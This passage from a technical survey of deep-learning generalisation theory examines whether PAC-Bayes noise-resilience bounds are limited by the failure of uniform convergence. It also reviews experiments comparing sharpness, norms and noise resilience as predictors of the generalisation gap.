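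The table sets these methods beside Nagarajan and Kolter's bound.

| Method | Main assumption | Network covered | Dependence on depth | Reported size or trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Bounded layer norms and Jacobians, no pre-activation near zero | Trained ReLU network | Factor of D, and norms that grew exponentially in experiments | Larger than spectral-norm bounds except at depth 28 |
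| Wei and Ma, augmented loss | Bounded layer norms and Jacobians; for ReLU, also no pre-activation near zero | Trained network | Polynomial if norms and Jacobians stay small | Leading term well below the product of spectral norms |
| Wei and Ma, all-layer margin | Zero training error and large all-layer margins | Trained network, including ReLU | Sum over layers if the margins stay large | Lower validation error when used in training |
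| Banerjee and colleagues | Large margins, and low curvature for weights that moved far | Trained ReLU network | Through the extra margin | Falls with more data, rises with random labels |
| Muthukumar and Sulam | Enough units far below zero | Trained ReLU network | Product of reduced norms in the margin threshold | Below 1 on MNIST with one hidden layer of width 100 |
| Clerico and colleagues | Smooth objective along the training path | Network trained from one random initialisation | No explicit factor | Grows without limit as training continues |
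| *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework* | Noise harmless on all inputs at once | Trained network | Varies with the sensitivity assumption | Comparable to or tighter than earlier norm-based bounds |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker | Bounded intervals for the weights | Average over training sets | Intervals widen with each layer | Orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous stability bounds |

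## Is the method limited by being a form of uniform convergence?

Nagarajan and Kolter's transfer theorem shows that a network that meets the noise-resilience conditions on the training inputs also meets them on most unseen inputs. The theorem holds for every such network, regardless of how its weights were found, so it is a form of uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test error are close for every network in a class at once. The class is narrow, containing only networks that resist noise on the training inputs, but the proof uses no fact about gradient descent. Nagarajan's thesis places these results among its data-dependent uniform convergence bounds.

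The same two researchers, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), also cast doubt on all guarantees of this kind in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They constructed learning problems in which training produces accurate classifiers but every uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous.

### More data, larger bounds

Test error falls as the training set grows, so a bound that explains it should fall at a similar rate. Their doubts began when they checked whether bounds based on the norms of the weights, including the spectral-norm bounds, do this. They trained networks on different numbers m of MNIST digits, each time until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, and compared the bounds with the test error.

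| Network and batch size | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | m^−0.43 | m^0.68 |
| Same training with 32 examples per step | m^−0.44 | m^−0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.35 | m^−0.066 |

In the first row, sixteen times as much data lowers the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raises the bounds by a factor of 6.6. The bounds fall in the other two rows, but much more slowly than the error.

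This happens because the numerators grow with m. In the first setting, the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The noise-resilience bound, which was not plotted, avoids the product but contains the distance divided by σ√m. If σ is fixed, that ratio falls no faster than m^−0.1, so sixteen times the data reduces it by a factor of at most about 1.3. If the pre-activations follow the normal model used earlier, σ shrinks like 1/m, and the bound grows at least as fast as m^0.9.

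A different centre for the prior would not solve this, because two networks that start from the same weights and train on different samples also end up further apart as m grows. All the networks on the straight line between them had the same test error. Training therefore seems to reach a single wide basin of low test error, and more data spreads the trained networks further apart within it. The width makes the bounds worse here, although researchers usually consider a wide minimum a good sign.

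These measurements might only mean that the norms are a poor measure of complexity. To rule out every other measure as well, Nagarajan and Kolter needed an example they could analyse completely.

### A classifier that fails on its reflected training set

The example is a linear classifier with two classes. Each input has a signal part x_s and a noise part x_n. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part has N independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/N, so its squared length is close to 32 and it contains no information about the label. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After m examples the weights are

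w_s = 2mu and w_n = the sum of y·x_n over the training examples.

The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights have memorised the noise in the training set.

With m = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the signal contributes exactly 4 to the margin on a fresh input, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/N), or about 1. The classifier therefore errs on about one in 25,000 fresh inputs. On a training example, w_n contains that example's own noise, which adds the noise's squared length of 32, so the margin is about 36.

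If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the memorised noise subtracts 32 from each margin. The margins drop to about −28, and the classifier gets every reflected example wrong. The reflected set has the same distribution as the original training set, because Gaussian noise is as likely as its negative.

A uniform bound may fail for a fraction δ of training sets, and we call the rest good. The smallest class it can cover contains only the classifiers that training returns from good sets. A random training set is good with probability at least 1 − δ, and so is its reflection. The classifier trained on the original set almost always has a low test error and misclassifies the whole reflection. If δ is at most 1/4, all of this must hold for some training set. The classifier from that set is in the class, and has a test error of at most a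 tiny ε but an error of 1 on the reflection, which is also a good set. A uniform bound on the difference between test error and training error must therefore be at least 1 − ε.

Letting the bound differ between classifiers does not help, because the same argument works for most classifiers individually. Raising the margin threshold does not help either. If the average margin loss is 0 on the training set, 1 on its reflection and b on fresh inputs, the two gaps from the loss on fresh inputs are b and 1 − b, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more.

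Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even with 65,536 training examples, although its test error fell as m^−0.5, where m is the number of training examples. When the outer radius was 2, the network classified the moved points correctly and the argument no longer worked. The failure therefore depends on the task, and nobody has shown that it explains the size of the bounds for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation.

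### Noise resilience does not prevent the failure

On the reflected set, the training error is far above the test error. A bound on test error only has to rule out the test error being far above the training error, so the argument might not apply to a purely one-sided theory. Nagarajan and Kolter say that making the existing tools one-sided is not trivial.

PAC-Bayes bounds usually come from a limit on the divergence between average training error and average test error. This divergence is large whichever of the two is higher, so the limit is two-sided even though the bounds look one-sided. The paper shows that this is true of both the noise-resilience bound and the one by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, so neither can approach zero in the linear example. It proves that the noise-resilience bound has a lower limit of about e^(−3/2), or 0.22. Nagarajan and Kolter call such guarantees nearly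 vacuous, which is too strong for 0.22, since guessing gives an error of 0.5.

They do not check whether the linear classifier meets the noise-resilience conditions, but the numbers above are enough to do so. Two conditions suffice, one on the input norm and one on the margin. Every training input has a norm of about 5.7, and the margins are typically all above 32. Noise with σ = 1 changes the score with a standard deviation of about 5.7, so it moves the margin by more than 16, half the threshold of 32, in about 0.5% of draws. This is below the 1.6% that the ordering rule allows, so the classifier meets the conditions even though the noise is more than five times as large as a typical weight.

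The theorem therefore applies, but the bound is useless. The weight vector has length 6√m, so the main term, 2‖w‖/(σ√m), equals 12/σ, which is 12 at σ = 1, and more data does not reduce it. The term is below 1 only if σ > 12, and the score would then vary with a standard deviation of 68, almost twice the training margin.

No other prior would make the bound useful. Reflected inputs have the same norms as the originals, so the classifier resists noise there too, and its noisy copies make the same mistakes it does. Let b be the copies' average margin loss on fresh data. Their loss on the training set is near 0, so the PAC-Bayes inequality holds only if KL/m is at least about ln(1/(1 − b)). Their loss on the reflected set is near 1, so KL/m must also be at least about ln(1/b). The larger of these two values is at least ln 2, and with KL/m = ln 2 even the tightest form of the inequality cannot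 certify a loss below 1/2. A network can thus be very resilient to noise and still have the memorised details that make uniform bounds useless.

### Replacing the classifier before applying uniform convergence

In the linear example, the trouble comes entirely from w_n, and setting it to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turned this kind of replacement into a general method. For a learned classifier h and a surrogate Q, which may be random, they split the average generalisation gap into three parts:

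test(h) − train(h) = [test(h) − test(Q)] + [test(Q) − train(Q)] + [train(Q) − train(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. The surrogate may make some training errors, as long as it leaves out the details that cause errors on the reflected data.

Their main classification example uses inputs of 2d bits, with a label that depends on whether more than d of them are 1. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training inputs, so its test error is tiny, but uniform convergence fails as before. To build the surrogate, they discard the first k bits of every training input and average over the classifiers that training could have returned given the remaining bits. This leaves the average test error unchanged, so the first part of the sum is zero. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, discarding 20 bits gives a bound of about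 0.014 on the average generalisation gap, while discarding only 10 makes the bound vacuous.

They treat linear regression similarly. The learned predictor fits noisy labels exactly, and the surrogate is what the same method would return if the labels had no noise. After Alexander Tsigler noticed that their first version was missing a hypothesis, they proved the result under the conditions that Bartlett and colleagues had already used for this problem.

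Nagarajan and Kolter remark that, in their example, no bound for the classifier without w_n can extend to the original. This is true only if the extended bound must also be a uniform convergence bound. A direct calculation, which they use to prove the low test error, can extend the bound by showing that w_n rarely changes the answer on a fresh input. That calculation relies on the known distribution of the noise. The surrogate method also needs a bound on test(h) − test(Q) that comes from outside uniform convergence, and for a deep network trained on photographs there is no formula for the data distribution to calculate it from. The defence is therefore partial, because it explains how uniform convergence can contribute to a proof but leaves out the step from noisy copies to the trained network, which noise-resilience proofs were meant to supply.

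### Using the training algorithm

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) distinguishes bounds that hold for any algorithm from bounds that make assumptions about the algorithm. Some bounds of the first kind assign one complexity to the whole class, while others assign a different complexity to each network. The noise-resilience bound is one of the latter, but this is not enough to avoid the failure in the linear example. Avoiding it requires information about how training picks its classifier, or about the data.

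Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as one alternative. In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Feldman and Vondrak (2018) prove a bound of order √((β + 1/m) ln(1/δ)) on the generalisation gap of any algorithm whose loss changes by at most β when one training example changes. But uniform stability requires this change to be small at every possible input. For the linear classifier, replacing one training example corrects an error on that example's reflection, so β is 1 for the error rate. The replacement has almost no effect on a typical fresh input, so a useful stability bound here would have to average over inputs.

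The exact solution that training finds can also matter. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies generalisation without uniform convergence and distinguishes classifiers that maximise the margin from those whose margin is merely large, which can generalise badly. A condition that only requires the margin to exceed some threshold does not make this distinction.

### Can any bound be tight everywhere?

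*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any estimate of test error computed from the training set and the learned classifier can be accurate for all algorithms and all distributions. This question is broader than whether uniform convergence bounds can be accurate.

An estimator that receives only the learned function and the training data cannot predict test error accurately for every algorithm if the class is rich compared with the data. Take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, choose the true labelling at random, and draw at most d/2 training examples. One algorithm happens to return the true labelling, so its test error is 0. Another returns a random labelling that fits the training set. It mislabels about half of the unseen inputs, so its test error is at least about 1/4. The estimator's input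 has the same distribution in both cases, so its estimate must be off by about 1/8 or more in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some suitable set of problems well, no estimate of its error can be accurate across all problems, even if the estimate uses knowledge of the algorithm. In one example with 11 classes, the test error is always either 0 or about 0.91, and no estimator comes within 0.45 of it with probability above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing between the two values at random.

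Gastpar and colleagues count flatness measures based on sharpness and PAC-Bayes among the bounds their first theorem covers, but acknowledge that others may disagree. They add that sharpness might still be a good estimate for networks that gradient descent trains from random weights. Their theorem shows only that a bound valid for every distribution must be loose for some combinations of algorithm and distribution, so the noise-resilience bound need not be loose for a network trained on photographs. This is a weaker result than the linear example, in which one particular algorithm and distribution make every two-sided uniform bound fail. They recommend that authors state the distributions or algorithms for which they expect a bound to be tight, and the noise-resilience theorem has no such statement.

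### Most networks instead of all

A guarantee can also cover most of the networks that fit the data rather than all of them. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove such a guarantee for a learning rule that draws weights uniformly at random, within fixed limits, from all those that fit the training set. The rule is meant to isolate what the architecture contributes. They note that it is infeasible to run, and they do not analyse gradient descent.

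Suppose a small ReLU network of width w and depth d, called a witness, computes the true function to within a set precision. Then a large network of width W and depth D drawn by this rule mispredicts a new input with probability at most of order wdWD/m, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. A network that errs with probability above t fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − t)^m, so bad networks that fit the data occupy little volume on average. Madhow and Wang find enough good networks by copying the witness into some units of the large network and keeping the rest inactive. The outgoing weights of the inactive units can then take any value, which gives a large family of networks with the same outputs.

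The proof uses parameter stability to let each copied weight vary within an interval. If the copied weights had to match the witness exactly, the family would have zero volume. The less the witness's outputs change when its weights change slightly, the wider the intervals can be. The relevant stability is that of the small witness, over the whole range of inputs and for worst-case changes to its weights. The proof does not use any noise resilience of the large network that the rule draws. For a general witness, the sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth, but only its logarithm enters the bound, as the factor d.

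The theorem allows some networks that fit the data to generalise badly, so it is not a uniform convergence statement. It is still loose at ordinary sizes. For example, a witness might have width 10 and depth 3 inside a network of width 100 and depth 10, with weights and ten inputs between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.01. Even with the unspecified constant set to 1, the general formula does not fall below 1 until there are more than 700,000 examples, though the large network has only about 92,000 weights.

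### Which noise-based bounds are affected

The objection applies to bounds that cover the trained network through a two-sided guarantee for every network in a class. This includes bounds that avoid the condition on small pre-activations, such as the one by Banerjee and colleagues. All these bounds remain valid, but none can be small in problems like the linear example.

| Bound | Does the objection apply? | Reason |
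|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter, noise resilience | Yes | Holds for every network that meets the conditions |
| Muthukumar and Sulam | Yes | Uses the same transfer theorem |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, spectral norms | Yes | Holds for all weights at once |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Yes | Moves from noisy copies to all trained networks |
| Wei and Ma, both bounds | Yes | Covering numbers give uniform convergence |
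| Dziugaite and Roy, stochastic network | Not necessarily | Noise can erase the memorised details |
| Arora and colleagues, compressed network | Not necessarily | Compression can discard the memorised details |
| Clerico and colleagues | No | Covers a single random draw and uses the training path |
| Madhow and Wang | No | Covers most networks that fit the data, by volume |

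## Do networks that resist noise have lower test error in experiments?

A generalisation bound can be valid and still be useless for comparing networks. If the bound is 5 for one network and 6 for another, the second may still have the lower test error, because both values are only upper limits. A quantity can also rank networks correctly even if nobody can derive a bound from it. Experimenters therefore test the quantities used in the bounds separately. They train many networks, measure noise resilience and the size of the weights using only the training set, and check whether these measurements rank the networks in the same order as test error does. In most of these experiments the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the generalisation gap is nearly equal to the test error.

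### Random labels and confusion sets

Neyshabur and colleagues began with the comparison of true and random CIFAR-10 labels described earlier, in which sharpness alone ranked the smaller networks wrongly but sharpness combined with the KL divergence did better. They used VGG networks and let the worst-case noise change each weight w by up to 0.0005(|w| + 1). They plotted sharpness against KL for a range of noise levels to avoid deciding how much each should count. Adding training examples raised these curves much more for random labels than for true ones, which makes sense because the network has to memorise every extra random label.

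Random labels change the task, so a second experiment kept the task fixed. Each network had to fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images, which varied in size. All the networks had zero error on the correctly labelled images, but their test error rose with the size of the confusion set. Sharpness alone again predicted test error poorly. At a fixed expected sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger norms, which is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound. However, fitting the extra examples in a larger confusion set could raise the norm by itself.

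The joint measure of sharpness and norm failed to track test error in a third experiment, on networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training set, and the test error kept falling as the networks got wider. The joint measure fell too, but only up to 128 units.

### Thousands of networks

These experiments each varied one thing, but Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on networks that differed in batch size, learning rate (the step size of gradient descent), optimiser, depth, width, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Three values for each of these seven settings gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped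 training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise that loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test error.

They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0. However, τ can overstate how good a measure is. For example, a measure that used only the depth of a network, and guessed when the depths were equal, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in just one of the seven choices and averaged the results. The depth measure's average is only 0.11.

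The measure of noise resilience is the inverse of the largest noise that kept the training error at or below 0.1, so a higher value means less resilience. In the table, "relative" means the noise was scaled to the size of each weight.

| Measure | Overall τ | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case noise, relative | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Random noise, relative | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Norm divided by worst-case noise | 0.400 | 0.398 |
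| Norm divided by random noise | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random error of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Noise resilience predicted the generalisation gap better than any other family of measures. Resilience to worst-case noise had a controlled score of 0.516, which means that it ranked about 76% of pairs of networks correctly, slightly better than someone who knew each true gap to within about 2 percentage points. Resilience to random noise, which the PAC-Bayes proofs use, ranked about 66% correctly, and much of that came from depth. It scored 0.896 when only depth varied but −0.215 when only dropout varied, which means that in the dropout comparisons the less resilient network more often had the smaller gap.

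Two of the results count against the bounds. The norm divided by the noise did not rank networks much better than the noise alone, although the 2017 experiments had suggested that both were needed. Networks that had moved further from their initial weights also tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. That distance is the numerator of the main term in Nagarajan and Kolter's noise-resilience bound, so the numerator tended to be larger for networks with smaller gaps.

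### Failures that averages hide

An average score can hide settings where a measure is always wrong. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) looked for such settings by comparing pairs of networks that differed in one choice, such as a depth of 2 or 3. The researchers trained ten networks for each option, giving 100 comparisons per setting, and discarded differences in the generalisation gap small enough to be sampling noise. In about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures ranked every pair wrongly in at least one setting.

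This standard is severe, because a measure fails it by doing badly in a single setting. Some measures did well in most settings, and most of them correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the effect of depth was much harder to predict. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness, with noise scaled to the weights, did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. When only depth changed on that dataset, no measure was much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several good ones. Most of their networks used dropout, but none in the later study did, so a measure's success can depend on which networks the experimenter trains.

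Width was difficult for a different reason. Making these networks wider hardly changed their generalisation gap, so there was little for any measure to predict, and only 328 of 4,000 settings remained after the filter.

### Noise in the hidden layers

Entrants in a 2020 NeurIPS competition had to predict the generalisation gap of trained networks from their weights and training data. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, came fifth with a measure of noise resilience. They added Gaussian noise to each layer's output, scaled to the size of that output, and recorded the relative squared change in the next layer's pre-activations. They then averaged its logarithm over layers and training examples.

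Ignoring bias terms, averaging the ratio over the noise gives Arora and colleagues' noise sensitivity divided by the number of inputs to the layer. This average is therefore closely related to the layer cushion, which they compared in two networks and found to be larger in the one trained on true labels than in the one trained on shuffled labels. However, the ratio measures resilience to noise in the signal, and only across one layer at a time.

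Entrants in the competition could see the test errors for public tasks but only their scores for development tasks. Private tasks decided the result. The score was the mutual information between the measure and the gap, given the networks' training choices. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

| Measure | Public | Development | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
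| Noise stability, layer by layer | 2.66 | 1.45 | 6.51 |
| Noise stability, input to output | 6.21 | 1.64 | 2.10 |
| All-layer margin (approximate) | 12.79 | 3.30 | 2.50 |
| Margin combined with Jacobians | 2.81 | 9.38 | 4.01 |
| Distance from input to nearest error (approximate) | 1.93 | 7.36 | 1.34 |

A different measure came first in each column. On the private tasks, the winning measure in the table scored between 7.8 and 9.6 on three and only 0.67 on the fourth. Morwani and colleagues conclude that the best measure varies from task to task. The score is also based on mutual information, which ignores direction, so a measure would score just as well if the more resilient networks had the larger generalisation gaps. The fifth place is therefore evidence that noise resilience carries information about test error, but not that more resilient networks have lower test error.

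### The same test error, different measurements

Small changes in training often have little effect on a network's test error, and a good measure should then change little too. *Position* tests whether measures meet this standard by varying the learning rate, the optimiser and the stopping rule for three architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Among networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, the typical ratio between two values of the same measure was as follows.

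| Measure | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse of tolerated noise, relative to each weight | 1.3 |
| Inverse of tolerated noise, absolute | 1.5 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, norm divided by noise | 1.7 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The noise measures vary far less than the norms and distances. This alone is weak evidence that they explain test error, because the number of weights does not vary at all, and Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment showed that it cannot explain test error. Whether a ratio of 1.5 matters depends on how much the measure differs between networks that generalise well and those that do not.

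Comparisons between datasets count more strongly against the PAC-Bayes measure. With the same architecture and training settings, it had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors clearly differed. It also responded weakly to random labels. With 10,000 training examples and the optimiser Adam, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of random labels increased. With ordinary gradient descent and momentum at the same learning rate, it stayed at around 12 or 13. Changing the optimiser therefore affected the measure much more than corrupting the labels did. These results are compatible with the 2017 experiments, which compared true and random labels under a single training method, but they greatly limit what can be inferred from the measure's value for a single network.

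*Position* contrasts this with a bound based on the probability that an architecture with random weights fits the training set. That bound ranked the three datasets correctly. However, it is the same for every network that fits the data, whatever the optimiser, so it cannot explain why some generalise better than others. The paper recommends testing new measures against changes in training and in the data.

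### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, revisit the idea that sharpness must be considered alongside complexity to explain generalisation. They suspected that earlier studies lost information by combining the two into one number. They therefore compare only pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which the network with the lower values has the larger generalisation gap.

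The experiments compared four measures of sharpness and four of complexity. Two of the sharpness measures describe the curvature of the training loss, which is its response to infinitely small noise. The other two use large noise. One of these adds Gaussian noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.5 times the weight's size, and divides the average rise in training loss by 0.5 squared. The most reliable complexity measure was the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs after each input's mean score is subtracted.

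The table covers seven groups, each of 24 to 58 networks that share an architecture but differ in settings such as learning rate and batch size. Normalisation rescales the signals inside a network. For a single measure, the rate is the share of all pairs it ranks wrongly.

| Architecture and dataset | Curvature alone | Large noise alone | Function norm alone | Large noise and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
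| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% |

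Curvature alone was usually worse than guessing at predicting which of two networks had the larger gap between training and test error. Among vision transformers, the network with lower curvature had the larger gap in 85% of pairs. Resilience to large noise predicted the gap much better. The size of the noise affected the accuracy of these predictions more than whether the experimenters averaged over directions or searched for the worst one.

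The theory fits this result poorly, because the proof requires resilience to tiny noise, while the gap here was best predicted by resilience to noise large enough to flip many units. In the network of depth 8 and width 40 from Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, a typical initial weight is about 0.16, so noise of half that size has a standard deviation σ of about 0.08. The condition on the smallest pre-activation limits σ to roughly 0.00000005, more than a million times smaller. At that level no unit flips on the training inputs, and the loss responds to the noise almost entirely through its slope and curvature.

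The rates in the last column are low partly because the test leaves out every pair on which the two measures disagree. If two measures each rank 20% of pairs wrongly and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs and are wrong on 6% of the rest. For the first ResNet-18 group, the same calculation gives a rate of 5%, so the observed 1.5% suggests that noise and function norm complement each other. For the vision transformer with normalisation, it also gives about 5%, but the observed rate is 9.4%, not much better than for the function norm alone.

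This study also measures the gap as test loss minus training loss, rather than as a difference in error rates. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves its test error unchanged but raises the loss on inputs that the network confidently gets wrong. The function norm measures the size of the scores, so some of its success may come from predicting overconfidence.

The choice of complexity measure matters most when the networks are diverse. When Cheng and colleagues pooled 223 networks of six kinds, pairing large noise with the function norm gave a contradiction rate of 2.7%, while pairing it with the norm of the weights gave 30.7%. The norm of the weights is the complexity measure that comes from a prior centred on the origin. They conclude that sharpness and complexity together explain much of the variation in most settings, but they leave open whether the WideResNets without normalisation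 need better measures or some third factor.

The study kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, so they all fit their training data almost perfectly. Its results may not apply to the language models for which Finzi and colleagues computed bounds, because those models have a training loss of around 2 nats per token.

### Is flatness the reason?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known attempt to use flatness deliberately. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. *Position* notes that SAM typically improves accuracy.

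SAM changes the whole course of training and may improve the network in ways other than making it flatter, so its results do not show that flatness causes low test error. The theorems of Wen, Li and Ma, described earlier, support this possibility because they show that flatness does not always imply good generalisation. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about weight decay. Penalising large weights often lowers test error, but the norm of the weights does not reliably predict which of many trained networks generalises best.

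A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding a measure to the training objective can make training harder, in which case the measure might not fall. Ordinary gradient descent may also keep the measure low already, so that an explicit penalty adds nothing.

A cleaner test would change only sharpness. Rescaling the layers, as described earlier, does this for noise of a fixed size, so low sharpness of that kind cannot by itself be the cause of low test error. *Position* does something similar during training. In a network with normalisation after each hidden layer, a suitable schedule of growing learning rates makes the weights larger without changing the function the network computes at each step. The PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10%.

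Rescaling does not affect sharpness if the noise is proportional to each weight's size. Changing that kind of sharpness generally requires changing the network's function too, so any effect on test error could come from other properties of the new function.

A measure can predict test error without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A valid generalisation bound depends on the norm of those weights, and the norm can be a good predictor because it reflects how easily the data separate. But doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any prediction. Noise resilience could likewise be a sign that training found a simple rule in the data.

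A training choice, such as the learning rate, may still affect both noise resilience and test error without a direct link between them. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues held up to two of the seven choices fixed at a time and calculated how much information a measure still gave about which of two networks had the larger gap. They scored each measure from 0 to 1, using the fixed choices that gave it the lowest score. Relative worst-case noise scored 0.054 and relative random noise 0.024, compared with 0.0001 for a random measure and 0.164 for the true gap with a random error of 0.02. Noise resilience is therefore still linked to the gap under these controls, but the link is weak, and the test never held all seven choices fixed at once.
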